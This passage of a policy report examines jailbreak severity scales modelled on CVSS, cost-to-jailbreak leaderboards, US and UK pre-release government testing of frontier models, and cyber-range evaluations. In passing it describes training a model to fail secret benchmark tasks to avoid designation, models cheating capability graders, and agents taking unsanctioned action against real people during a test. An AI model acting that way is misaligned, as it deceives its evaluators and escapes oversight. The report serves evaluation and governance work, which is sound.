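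The formula is then:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

(If the impact is zero, so is the score.)

For example, a flaw might be easy to exploit over the internet, without logging in or tricking a user into doing anything, and have high impact on all three counts.

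Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

These add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

Log4Shell gets the same answers, except that the attack can spread beyond the vulnerable component. For such flaws, CVSS uses a different impact formula and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is about 10.7, which the cap reduces to 10.0. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* reports the same score.

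Log4Shell still has that score, years after defenders learned to detect it. A CVSS base score can stay in a database for years because it describes permanent features of the flaw. CVSS puts facts that change, such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, in a separate group of questions. CJS combines both kinds of fact in one total, so a CJS level means little without a date.

### Adding up categories

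The best-known technical objection to CVSS is that its formula does arithmetic on categories. "Low" and "high" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Yet the formula weights high impact about two and a half times as heavily as low impact (0.56 against 0.22). *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2018) objected that CVSS's designers had not justified turning the categories into numbers this way.

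The choice of weights has odd effects. If the flaw in the example let attackers read everything but not change anything or shut anything down, it would score 7.5. Letting them also alter and destroy the whole system would add only 2.3 points. That may be reasonable, but the formula contains no evidence that it is.

CJS has the same weakness. Suppose jailbreak X scores 3 for capability gain and 0 for ease of weaponization, jailbreak Y scores 2 for each, and they are equal on the other axes. Y scores higher on these two axes combined, by 4 to 3. But if the raters have only established that level 3 is higher than level 2, they could just as well number the levels of capability gain 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9. X would then score higher, by 5 to 4, and a developer would fix the two jailbreaks in the opposite order, even though the raters' judgment of each is unchanged.

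Version 4.0 of CVSS handled this more carefully. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare examples from the groups. They used the comparisons to rank the groups by severity, asked experts where the boundaries between the bands should lie, and only then assigned numbers. The scores still depend on expert opinion, but the experts judged whole flaws, so the designers did not have to assume that points on different questions are interchangeable.

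The same method would take much less work for jailbreaks. Even if every CJS axis had five levels, there would be only 625 combinations, and fewer after excluding those with no capability gain. Experts from several companies and governments could rank a sample of them in a few days. If their ranking matched the order of the CJS totals, that would be decent evidence that a simple sum works. If it didn't, Anthropic's partners would know which axis needed more weight.

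### Do raters agree?

A common scale is useful only if different people give the same jailbreak roughly the same score. CVSS scoring is still inconsistent after many years of use. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the scoring questions inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. Most knew about the problems and still found CVSS useful.

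Disagreement over a single answer can change a flaw's severity rating. In the 9.8 example, the score falls to 8.8 if a rater thinks the attacker needs an ordinary user's login, or to 8.1 if the rater instead thinks the attack is complex. Either change moves the flaw from critical to high, and many organisations fix critical flaws first.

Jailbreak raters will probably agree less often than CVSS raters. A CVSS rater can usually check whether an attack works over a network, but a CJS rater has to judge whether a model's output "significantly accelerates" an expert, which depends on the expert, the task and what the expert would otherwise have used. Having only five levels helps somewhat, because small disagreements often leave the level unchanged. But each level stands for several times as much harm as the one below, so even a one-level disagreement is large.

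Raters may also have something to gain from the score they give. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, reports that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared rubric would at least force a developer to say which axis it disagrees about, though it wouldn't decide who is right. In the June dispute, Anthropic could have argued for CJS-0, and officials could have used the discretionary rule to ask for a higher level.

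Several developers, CAISI and an independent evaluator could easily measure how much scorers disagree by each scoring the same twenty jailbreak reports without seeing the others' answers. They should do this before anyone attaches legal or commercial consequences to a CJS level, because afterwards the developers would have a reason to score low.

### A baseline that keeps moving

CVSS raters consider what an attacker could do to a system, but CVSS has no equivalent of the capability gain axis. To score that axis, a CJS rater has to consider how much the attacker could have done anyway, and the answer changes whenever a company releases a better model or security tool.

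One reason to measure severity this way is that blocking help attackers can easily get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders, who also want to find flaws. Anthropic applies the same principle to Fable 5's classifiers, which aim to block the discovery of flaws only when other widely available models can't easily find them. The principle also keeps a team from spending time on an old jailbreak when it has more urgent ones to fix.

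But the baseline is difficult to establish. Anthropic's examples of existing tools include scanners and public exploit frameworks, and its June outline added weaker AI models. Testers have to run those models on the task in question, and the result depends on how hard they try. A developer that wants a low score has a strong incentive to get the best possible results from its competitors' models. Capability tests are unreliable in other ways too, and all of their errors affect the CJS score.

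The baseline also makes one company's severity scores depend on other companies' decisions. Suppose a competitor releases an unsafeguarded model that can find a certain kind of software flaw. The capability gain from a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 find such flaws then falls, perhaps to zero. That drop is correct under Anthropic's definition, since the jailbreak no longer adds much. But the total danger to software users has gone up, while every score on the scale has stayed the same or gone down. A developer can use CJS to decide which of its jailbreaks to fix first, but the scores would mislead a government that used them to track whether AI was becoming more dangerous.

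One remedy would be to record an absolute score next to the relative one. Raters could note what the jailbroken model can do, such as finding a critical flaw in widely used software, and separately list which other tools could do the same on a given date. If the baseline changed, only the second entry would need an update.

### Severity is only part of risk

People have also used CVSS scores for more than their designers intended. For years US federal agencies set deadlines for fixing flaws mainly by CVSS score. According to Resilient Cyber, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure, because CVSS scores don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to them. The article also cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

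Security teams filled part of this gap with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. It uses data from several security companies and, according to Resilient Cyber, can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the work. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be harder to build because developers can see attempts in their own logs but outsiders mostly can't. Outsiders would have to rely on developers to share what they find.

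Resilient Cyber's main criticism of the CJS draft is that it leaves out where the model is running. Someone who jailbreaks a customer service chatbot may get some text they shouldn't have. The same technique could do far more damage if the model can act on a company's live systems without approval. This criticism is strong for agents, which carry out tasks with real tools, but weaker for the case Anthropic mainly had in mind, where the attacker is the user and takes the model's output away to use on someone else. CVSS lets each organisation adjust the base score for its own circumstances, but Resilient Cyber notes that most never do and expects the same with jailbreaks.

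### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum later took up the idea. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. Ferreira's headline does not mention the fourth, discoverability, but that may be only for brevity.

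The change of sponsor may matter more than any change to the axes. In July the scale belonged to one developer, which was working on it with its business partners. The Forum is a standing organisation with its own staff and a working group on AI and cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of December 2025. Anthropic did not name OpenAI or Meta as drafting partners in June, so the Forum could bring in two important developers. A seat on the board does not commit a company to using the scale, so the test of adoption will be whether OpenAI or Google publishes a score for a jailbreak of its own model.

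The Forum could also act as custodian, but it admits only companies that develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so governments and the researchers who find most jailbreaks can't join. Resilient Cyber had warned in the summer that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates would have the same credibility problem as the scores software makers give their own flaws.

The article's author would prefer OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, to host the scale. OWASP was already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8, whose founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The author is also a founding member and admits to being biased. Even so, the concern about ownership is reasonable. The Forum could address much of it by letting outside researchers appeal a score to someone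 who doesn't work for the developer. The author also feared that companies and regulators would end up with several incompatible scales, which has become more likely now that Anthropic, the Forum and OWASP have each published or proposed one.

### What it costs to break a model

A severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time. A buyer or a government can't use it to judge how well a model's safeguards work overall, because a model with one known CJS-3 jailbreak may be much safer than a model that nobody has tested. FAR.AI instead measures safeguards by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to break them.

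In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its researchers jailbroke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

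Cost is a useful measure because dollar amounts, unlike ordinal categories, can be compared as ratios. A model that costs $3,000 to break is ten times as expensive to break as one that costs $300. Cost also helps governments judge which attackers a model's safeguards would deter. Almost anyone can afford $300, while a cost of a million dollars would deter most criminals, though not a hostile state.

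The measure has limits too. "Held" means that the safeguards survived the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a more skilled team might have succeeded. Finding a new jailbreak may be expensive, but if the finder publishes it, the next attacker pays almost nothing. CJS accounts for this through discoverability, but a cost estimate must be repeated to reflect the change. The estimate also doesn't show what the attacker gets, so it needs to be paired with a capability test.

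FAR.AI's results also affect the CJS baseline. If anyone can unlock Grok 4.5 for under $300, then attackers arguably already have whatever help it can give. Raters might then give a lower score to a jailbreak of Fable 5 that yields the same help. Weak safeguards at one company would make a more careful company's failures look less serious, which is a reason to want a minimum standard for all companies.

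FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It consists entirely of defences that other developers already use on publicly available models, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet or would ruin its product. But such a standard only brings the weakest developers up to existing practice. If the best current safeguards are inadequate, a company could meet the standard and still be unsafe.

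The July results cover models that now have successors. The security company Gray Swan has more recent figures, but it uses yet another measure, the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the November 2026 reports from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

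Those small percentages are for a single attempt, and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one break in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 20 attempts, that is about 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On average, an attacker would need about 18 attempts to break the first and 71 to break the second. Multiplying those numbers by the price of an attempt gives a rough cost, which is how Gray Swan's measure relates to FAR.AI's. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and developers can ban accounts that keep trying. A single break may also fall well short of the reliable help that FAR.AI looks for.

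All of these measures could reward a developer for making its model refuse too much. A model that refused every question about chemistry would be very hard to break but nearly useless to a chemist. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, presents an index, launched on 1 December, that rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests under common methods of attack. On an index like this, the classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back online could gain points for blocking attacks and lose them for interrupting ordinary programmers.

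## How governments get access to models before release

Anyone can attack a model's safeguards once the model is released, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan do. Testing a model before release, or with its safeguards removed, requires the developer's help. The US and British governments get that help through three main arrangements, all officially voluntary.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI's agreements |
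|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | CAISI and the company, under a standing agreement | The developer, if it chooses | The institute and the company, under a standing agreement |
| What the government gets | Unreleased models, often without safeguards | "Covered frontier models", preferably near-final | Unreleased models |
| For how long | No published limit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No published limit |
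| Who sees the results | The company and federal agencies, sometimes the public | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The company, sometimes the public |
| Power to stop a release | None | None in the order itself | None |

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover the other frontier companies.

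Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. That total seems to include tests done after release, so it doesn't mean that CAISI had checked 40 models in advance. Cybersecurity Dive noted that NIST later removed the announcement.

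Under these agreements, the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's staff test it, and specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about real threats. The government learns what the model can do, and the developer gets findings it may or may not act on. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release.

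Testers want the safeguards off because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. Suppose a model can solve 80 out of 100 hacking problems but refuses 95% of requests for help with hacking. Someone testing the public version would see it solve about 4 (80 × 0.05) and might think it harmless.

To provide a version without safeguards, the developer can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs, but may also have to supply a model trained differently, because the model's refusals come from training. It would be worse for this version to be stolen or leaked than the one on sale, which is one reason rules on storage and staff access matter so much.

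The public used to see some of the results. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which UK AISI still lists on its website. In June 2026 CAISI received an order to stop publishing, which was supposed to be a pause while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models, but NIST's list of its publications includes no new assessments of American models. Its assessments of Chinese models have apparently become narrower too. In August, Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary in *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* why CAISI had stopped publishing information on the models' propaganda and censorship.

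### Section 3 of the executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the NSA a central role in a second route to pre-release access. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

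The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The phrase is slightly ambiguous because it could mean the threshold itself or the decision about a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) treats it as both.

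The same section told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has roughly these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The government handles the model under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
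4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to selected organizations, but the order sets no date or condition for public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027, government access would start on 30 January at the earliest, and the public might get the model in March, in June or never. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the terms.

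An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Trump declined to sign it because he thought it too regulatory, and the cut to 30 days was the only major change, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. The full process may also take more than 30 days, because that period applies to models that already count as covered. The order doesn't explain how the NSA is supposed to benchmark an unreleased model before the period starts, but presumably the developer has to provide some access earlier.

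Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a company can't avoid NSA oversight entirely by declining to hand over an unreleased model. The order directs the NSA to run its benchmark either way, and the agency could apply it to a model already on sale.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's evaluations, which NIST describes as unclassified, also cover biological and chemical dangers, so CAISI would have to identify such a model under its own agreements.

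### How voluntary is it?

Section 3 of the order ends with a provision that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Agencies therefore can't use section 3 as the basis for a licensing scheme, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, rested on export control powers. Section 5 also denies companies any right enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order.

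The government treated OpenAI less harshly that month. The company had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a preview for a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional.

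The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, but people on the right have made the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as creating an involuntary approval regime, and treated the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as confirmation.

The argument is convincing for June and early July, when officials had no finished framework and were improvising. It is harder to assess for the months since, because the public doesn't know which models have gone through the review or whether officials asked a company to hold any of them back. If this is licensing, it lacks the protections a licensing law would normally include, such as criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal.

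### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and reviewed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But just before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Perhaps the three had seen only the draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

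Most of what is known about the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings who spoke to Axios. They described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but neither term was clearly defined. During the 30 days, the government would limit which employees could use the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

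Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. Testing at that stage is more accurate because further training can change what a model can do. But if reviewers find a serious problem then, the developer has only a few weeks to fix it, with a launch date set and customers waiting.

It is less clear what the government would receive. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" might mean using a model through a service the company controls, or running a version inside a government environment. If a secret test is run through the company's service, the prompts pass through the company's computers, and the company could learn what the test contains unless it agrees not to look. Running a copy on government computers avoids that problem but gives thieves a second place to steal the model from. The Congressional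 Research Service makes a similar point about sensitive model details that collect in federal systems.

The NSA is also a customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", largely so that it could use them. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency was already trying out Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA may still judge models fairly, but because it wants powerful hacking models for its own work, it has an interest in which ones are released and who gets them first. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had yet provided an unreleased model through the new programme.

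#### Why leave out open-weight models?

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and modify the models. The executive order doesn't exclude these models, since its only test is cyber capability, but the August framework reportedly does. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

The administration wants American open models to spread. On the day companies learned of the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole planet to prefer them, as Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. A review before release could slow their spread, and it would burden small developers most. Many of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, and their makers are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.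 CAISI can still test those models after release, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

On security grounds, though, excluding open-weight models from the review is hard to defend. If reviewers miss a danger in a closed model, the developer can add a classifier or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so open-weight models need a check before release more than closed ones do. The exclusion does little harm while open models trail the closed frontier, but it would also exempt any open model that crossed the NSA's threshold. The administration may have had doubts too. A day after the meeting, the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework.

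#### Still unpublished

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the White House had still not released the text, and it doesn't appear to have come out since. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for it, and told the Daily Signal that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios reports that the threshold is also classified. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone.

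### Access in Britain

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. It has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The British government has also signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and UK AISI says each includes a commitment to work with it. Its roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, so people who know about secret threats work alongside those who run the tests.

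The institute tells a company what it has found, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back, as one of the institute's researchers explained in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). According to CEPA, before GPT-5's release in 2025 the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before launch. This is probably the clearest public example of early access changing a product. It worked because OpenAI had time to make the fixes and was willing to make them. The institute had no power to make OpenAI take that time or fix the problems.

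Britain has no equivalent of the NSA's designation, so a company doesn't have to guess whether its model crosses a secret threshold. UK AISI is also freer to publish. In 2026 it released a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It also released a report on an incident during one of its tests, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Britain's access is vulnerable because it depends on American companies, and so on American policy. Lutnick's June order applied to all foreign nationals, which would include the institute's British staff. Britain could lose some of its access under the August framework, which it has not been allowed to read. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, and Axios found it unclear whether those governments could qualify as trusted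 partners.

### The case for secret tests

Carmakers design for the US crash test, which is public. This is mostly harmless, because a car that protects a dummy tends to protect a person too. Designing for a capability test is riskier, because a model can be trained to do badly on the test and remain just as dangerous.

Suppose the NSA's benchmark had 100 hacking tasks and covered any model that solved at least 60. A model that can solve 70% of such tasks would normally score about 70. If its developer knew 30 of the tasks and trained the model to fail them, the score would drop to about 49 (70% of the other 70), and the model would avoid designation while keeping its general hacking ability. Developers have some incentive to do this, since a covered model faces more scrutiny and perhaps delay. Leaked tasks can also raise the score by accident, because training data comes largely from the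 internet. If the model had learned the answers to those same 30 tasks, it would score about 79.

Publication could also help attackers. A realistic test may include flaws that nobody has fixed, or methods that intelligence agencies want to keep secret. Detailed results would show criminals which model is best at which kind of break-in. Even the threshold could show hostile states what American agencies consider dangerous.

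These are good reasons to hide the tasks, and decent reasons to delay detailed results until a developer has improved its safeguards. They are much weaker reasons to hide how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company can object. The framework that the White House has withheld is supposed to mainly cover matters like these.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't reproduce a secret test, so only the people who built it could notice if a badly configured network or a faulty scoring script put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it with no outside validation. The Federation wants cleared research centres to act as independent assessors.

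Results that only officials can see are also hard to compare. If UK AISI found a model alarming and the NSA did not, outsiders couldn't tell whether the two had tested different abilities, used different thresholds or disagreed about the same evidence. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supports a role for the NSA, but argues in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that CAISI should be allowed to publish because open findings help other researchers and evaluators do better work.

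A developer can't easily contest a verdict if it doesn't know the criteria. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told the Daily Signal that nobody has a great understanding of what will put a model in the "penalty box". The executive order lets officials share assessments with developers, but *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. The engineers best able to explain a strange result may therefore be unable to see it.

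The burden falls more heavily on small companies, which have to decide whether to take part without knowing what they would be agreeing to. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies gain from being the ones that have read the rules, and reports that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Groups on both the left and right have asked for the framework to be published. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism, since officials could quietly give early access to a political ally, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's.

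Exam boards partly solve this problem by keeping the questions secret until the exam, but publishing the syllabus and marking rules in advance and the old papers afterwards. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of attack it tests and how it combines the scores, and release old tasks once vendors have fixed the flaws in them. That would still give developers some help in training against the test, and the agency might reasonably keep the exact threshold secret. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners, which the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write, would reveal nothing about the test.

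## What capability tests measure and how reliable they are

A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of how dangerous a model is, and that would be true even if the NSA published every task in its benchmark. Testers start from a threat scenario, choose a task to represent it, score the model on that task, and compare the score with a threshold that triggers a response. Each step involves judgement, and a mistake at one step affects the later ones.

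### From a threat to a response

Suppose a developer worries that a criminal gang will use its model to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies, recommends listing the attack's steps and looking for bottlenecks, the steps where the attackers would struggle without help. If the bottleneck is getting from one infected laptop to the hospital's servers, the developer can have the model try to take over a simulated network and count how often it succeeds. If the success rate passes a threshold, the developer might let only vetted security professionals use that ability.

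A threshold may be based on the wrong attacker. The Forum found that company thresholds mostly concern help for people with little skill and generally don't cover skilled, well-funded hackers, who could do the most damage. A model that novices can't direct could stay below such a threshold and still be very useful to a hostile state.

The task may also be easier or harder than the real attack. A simulated hospital usually has no IT staff who might notice an intruder, but it also has no forgotten computer that has gone years without an update.

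A capability score can be wrong if the model cheated. For example, if a model finds the answer in a stray file, an automatic grader may give it full marks for a break-in it didn't carry out. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its publications list, *Updates on AISI's work*.

Comparing the score with the threshold is often the weakest step, because most thresholds are written in words. The Forum acknowledges that companies haven't agreed on what "significant" help means, or on how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. One alternative is to estimate the harm in numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), with contributors from the nonprofit SaferAI, RAND, Cisco and elsewhere, tries to do this for AI-enabled attacks. The Forum says risk thresholds, which rely on such estimates, come closest to what people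 care about but are hard to apply reliably because the estimates are so uncertain.

Finally, the response has to suit the danger. Vetting users helps against criminals, but not against a model that attacks a network without anyone asking it to.

A high score also doesn't mean that harm will soon follow. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, reports that sceptics often cite OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it launched. This is a fair reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast, but it is weaker evidence that the abilities aren't real, because harm also depends on safeguards, how quickly criminals adopt a tool and how well their targets defend themselves.

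### UK AISI's simulated networks

UK AISI's simpler cyber tests are "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. These tasks test skills one at a time. To test longer attacks, the institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps without human help.

One of these, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that in spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 runs out of 10. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no defenders, and models were not penalized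 for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them.

A newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Cooling Tower simulates technology that runs industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck in the range's office systems.

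UK AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a route for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas, protected by measures including software that watches for malicious activity and a dedicated computer for administrators. The model started with access to the network but no login details. Its goal was to take control of the research area's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

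UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though UK AISI thinks it might have with more time, a bigger budget or different prompts. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

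The conditions matter a great deal here:

- UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe what the public can do with them.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding.
- One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
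- An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Because of the router error, the result is mainly evidence about what a model can do after it has a foothold. The next version of the range will have separate tests for breaking in and for moving around inside, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Some of the other conditions could have made the task easier or harder. A small network offers fewer ways in but also less to search, and without real users the model had nobody to trick into giving away a password. UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could all improve on it.

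The lack of defenders is probably the biggest gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of the tasks on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model had therefore barely improved on the skill that Zero Energy didn't test. Irregular also found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict Zero Energy's finding, but both can be right because the testers used different targets and have no shared definition of "hardened".

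### What ten runs can show

A model that succeeds in three of ten runs has an estimated success rate of 30%, but ten runs is a small sample. Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. The interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%.

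| Model | Network | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

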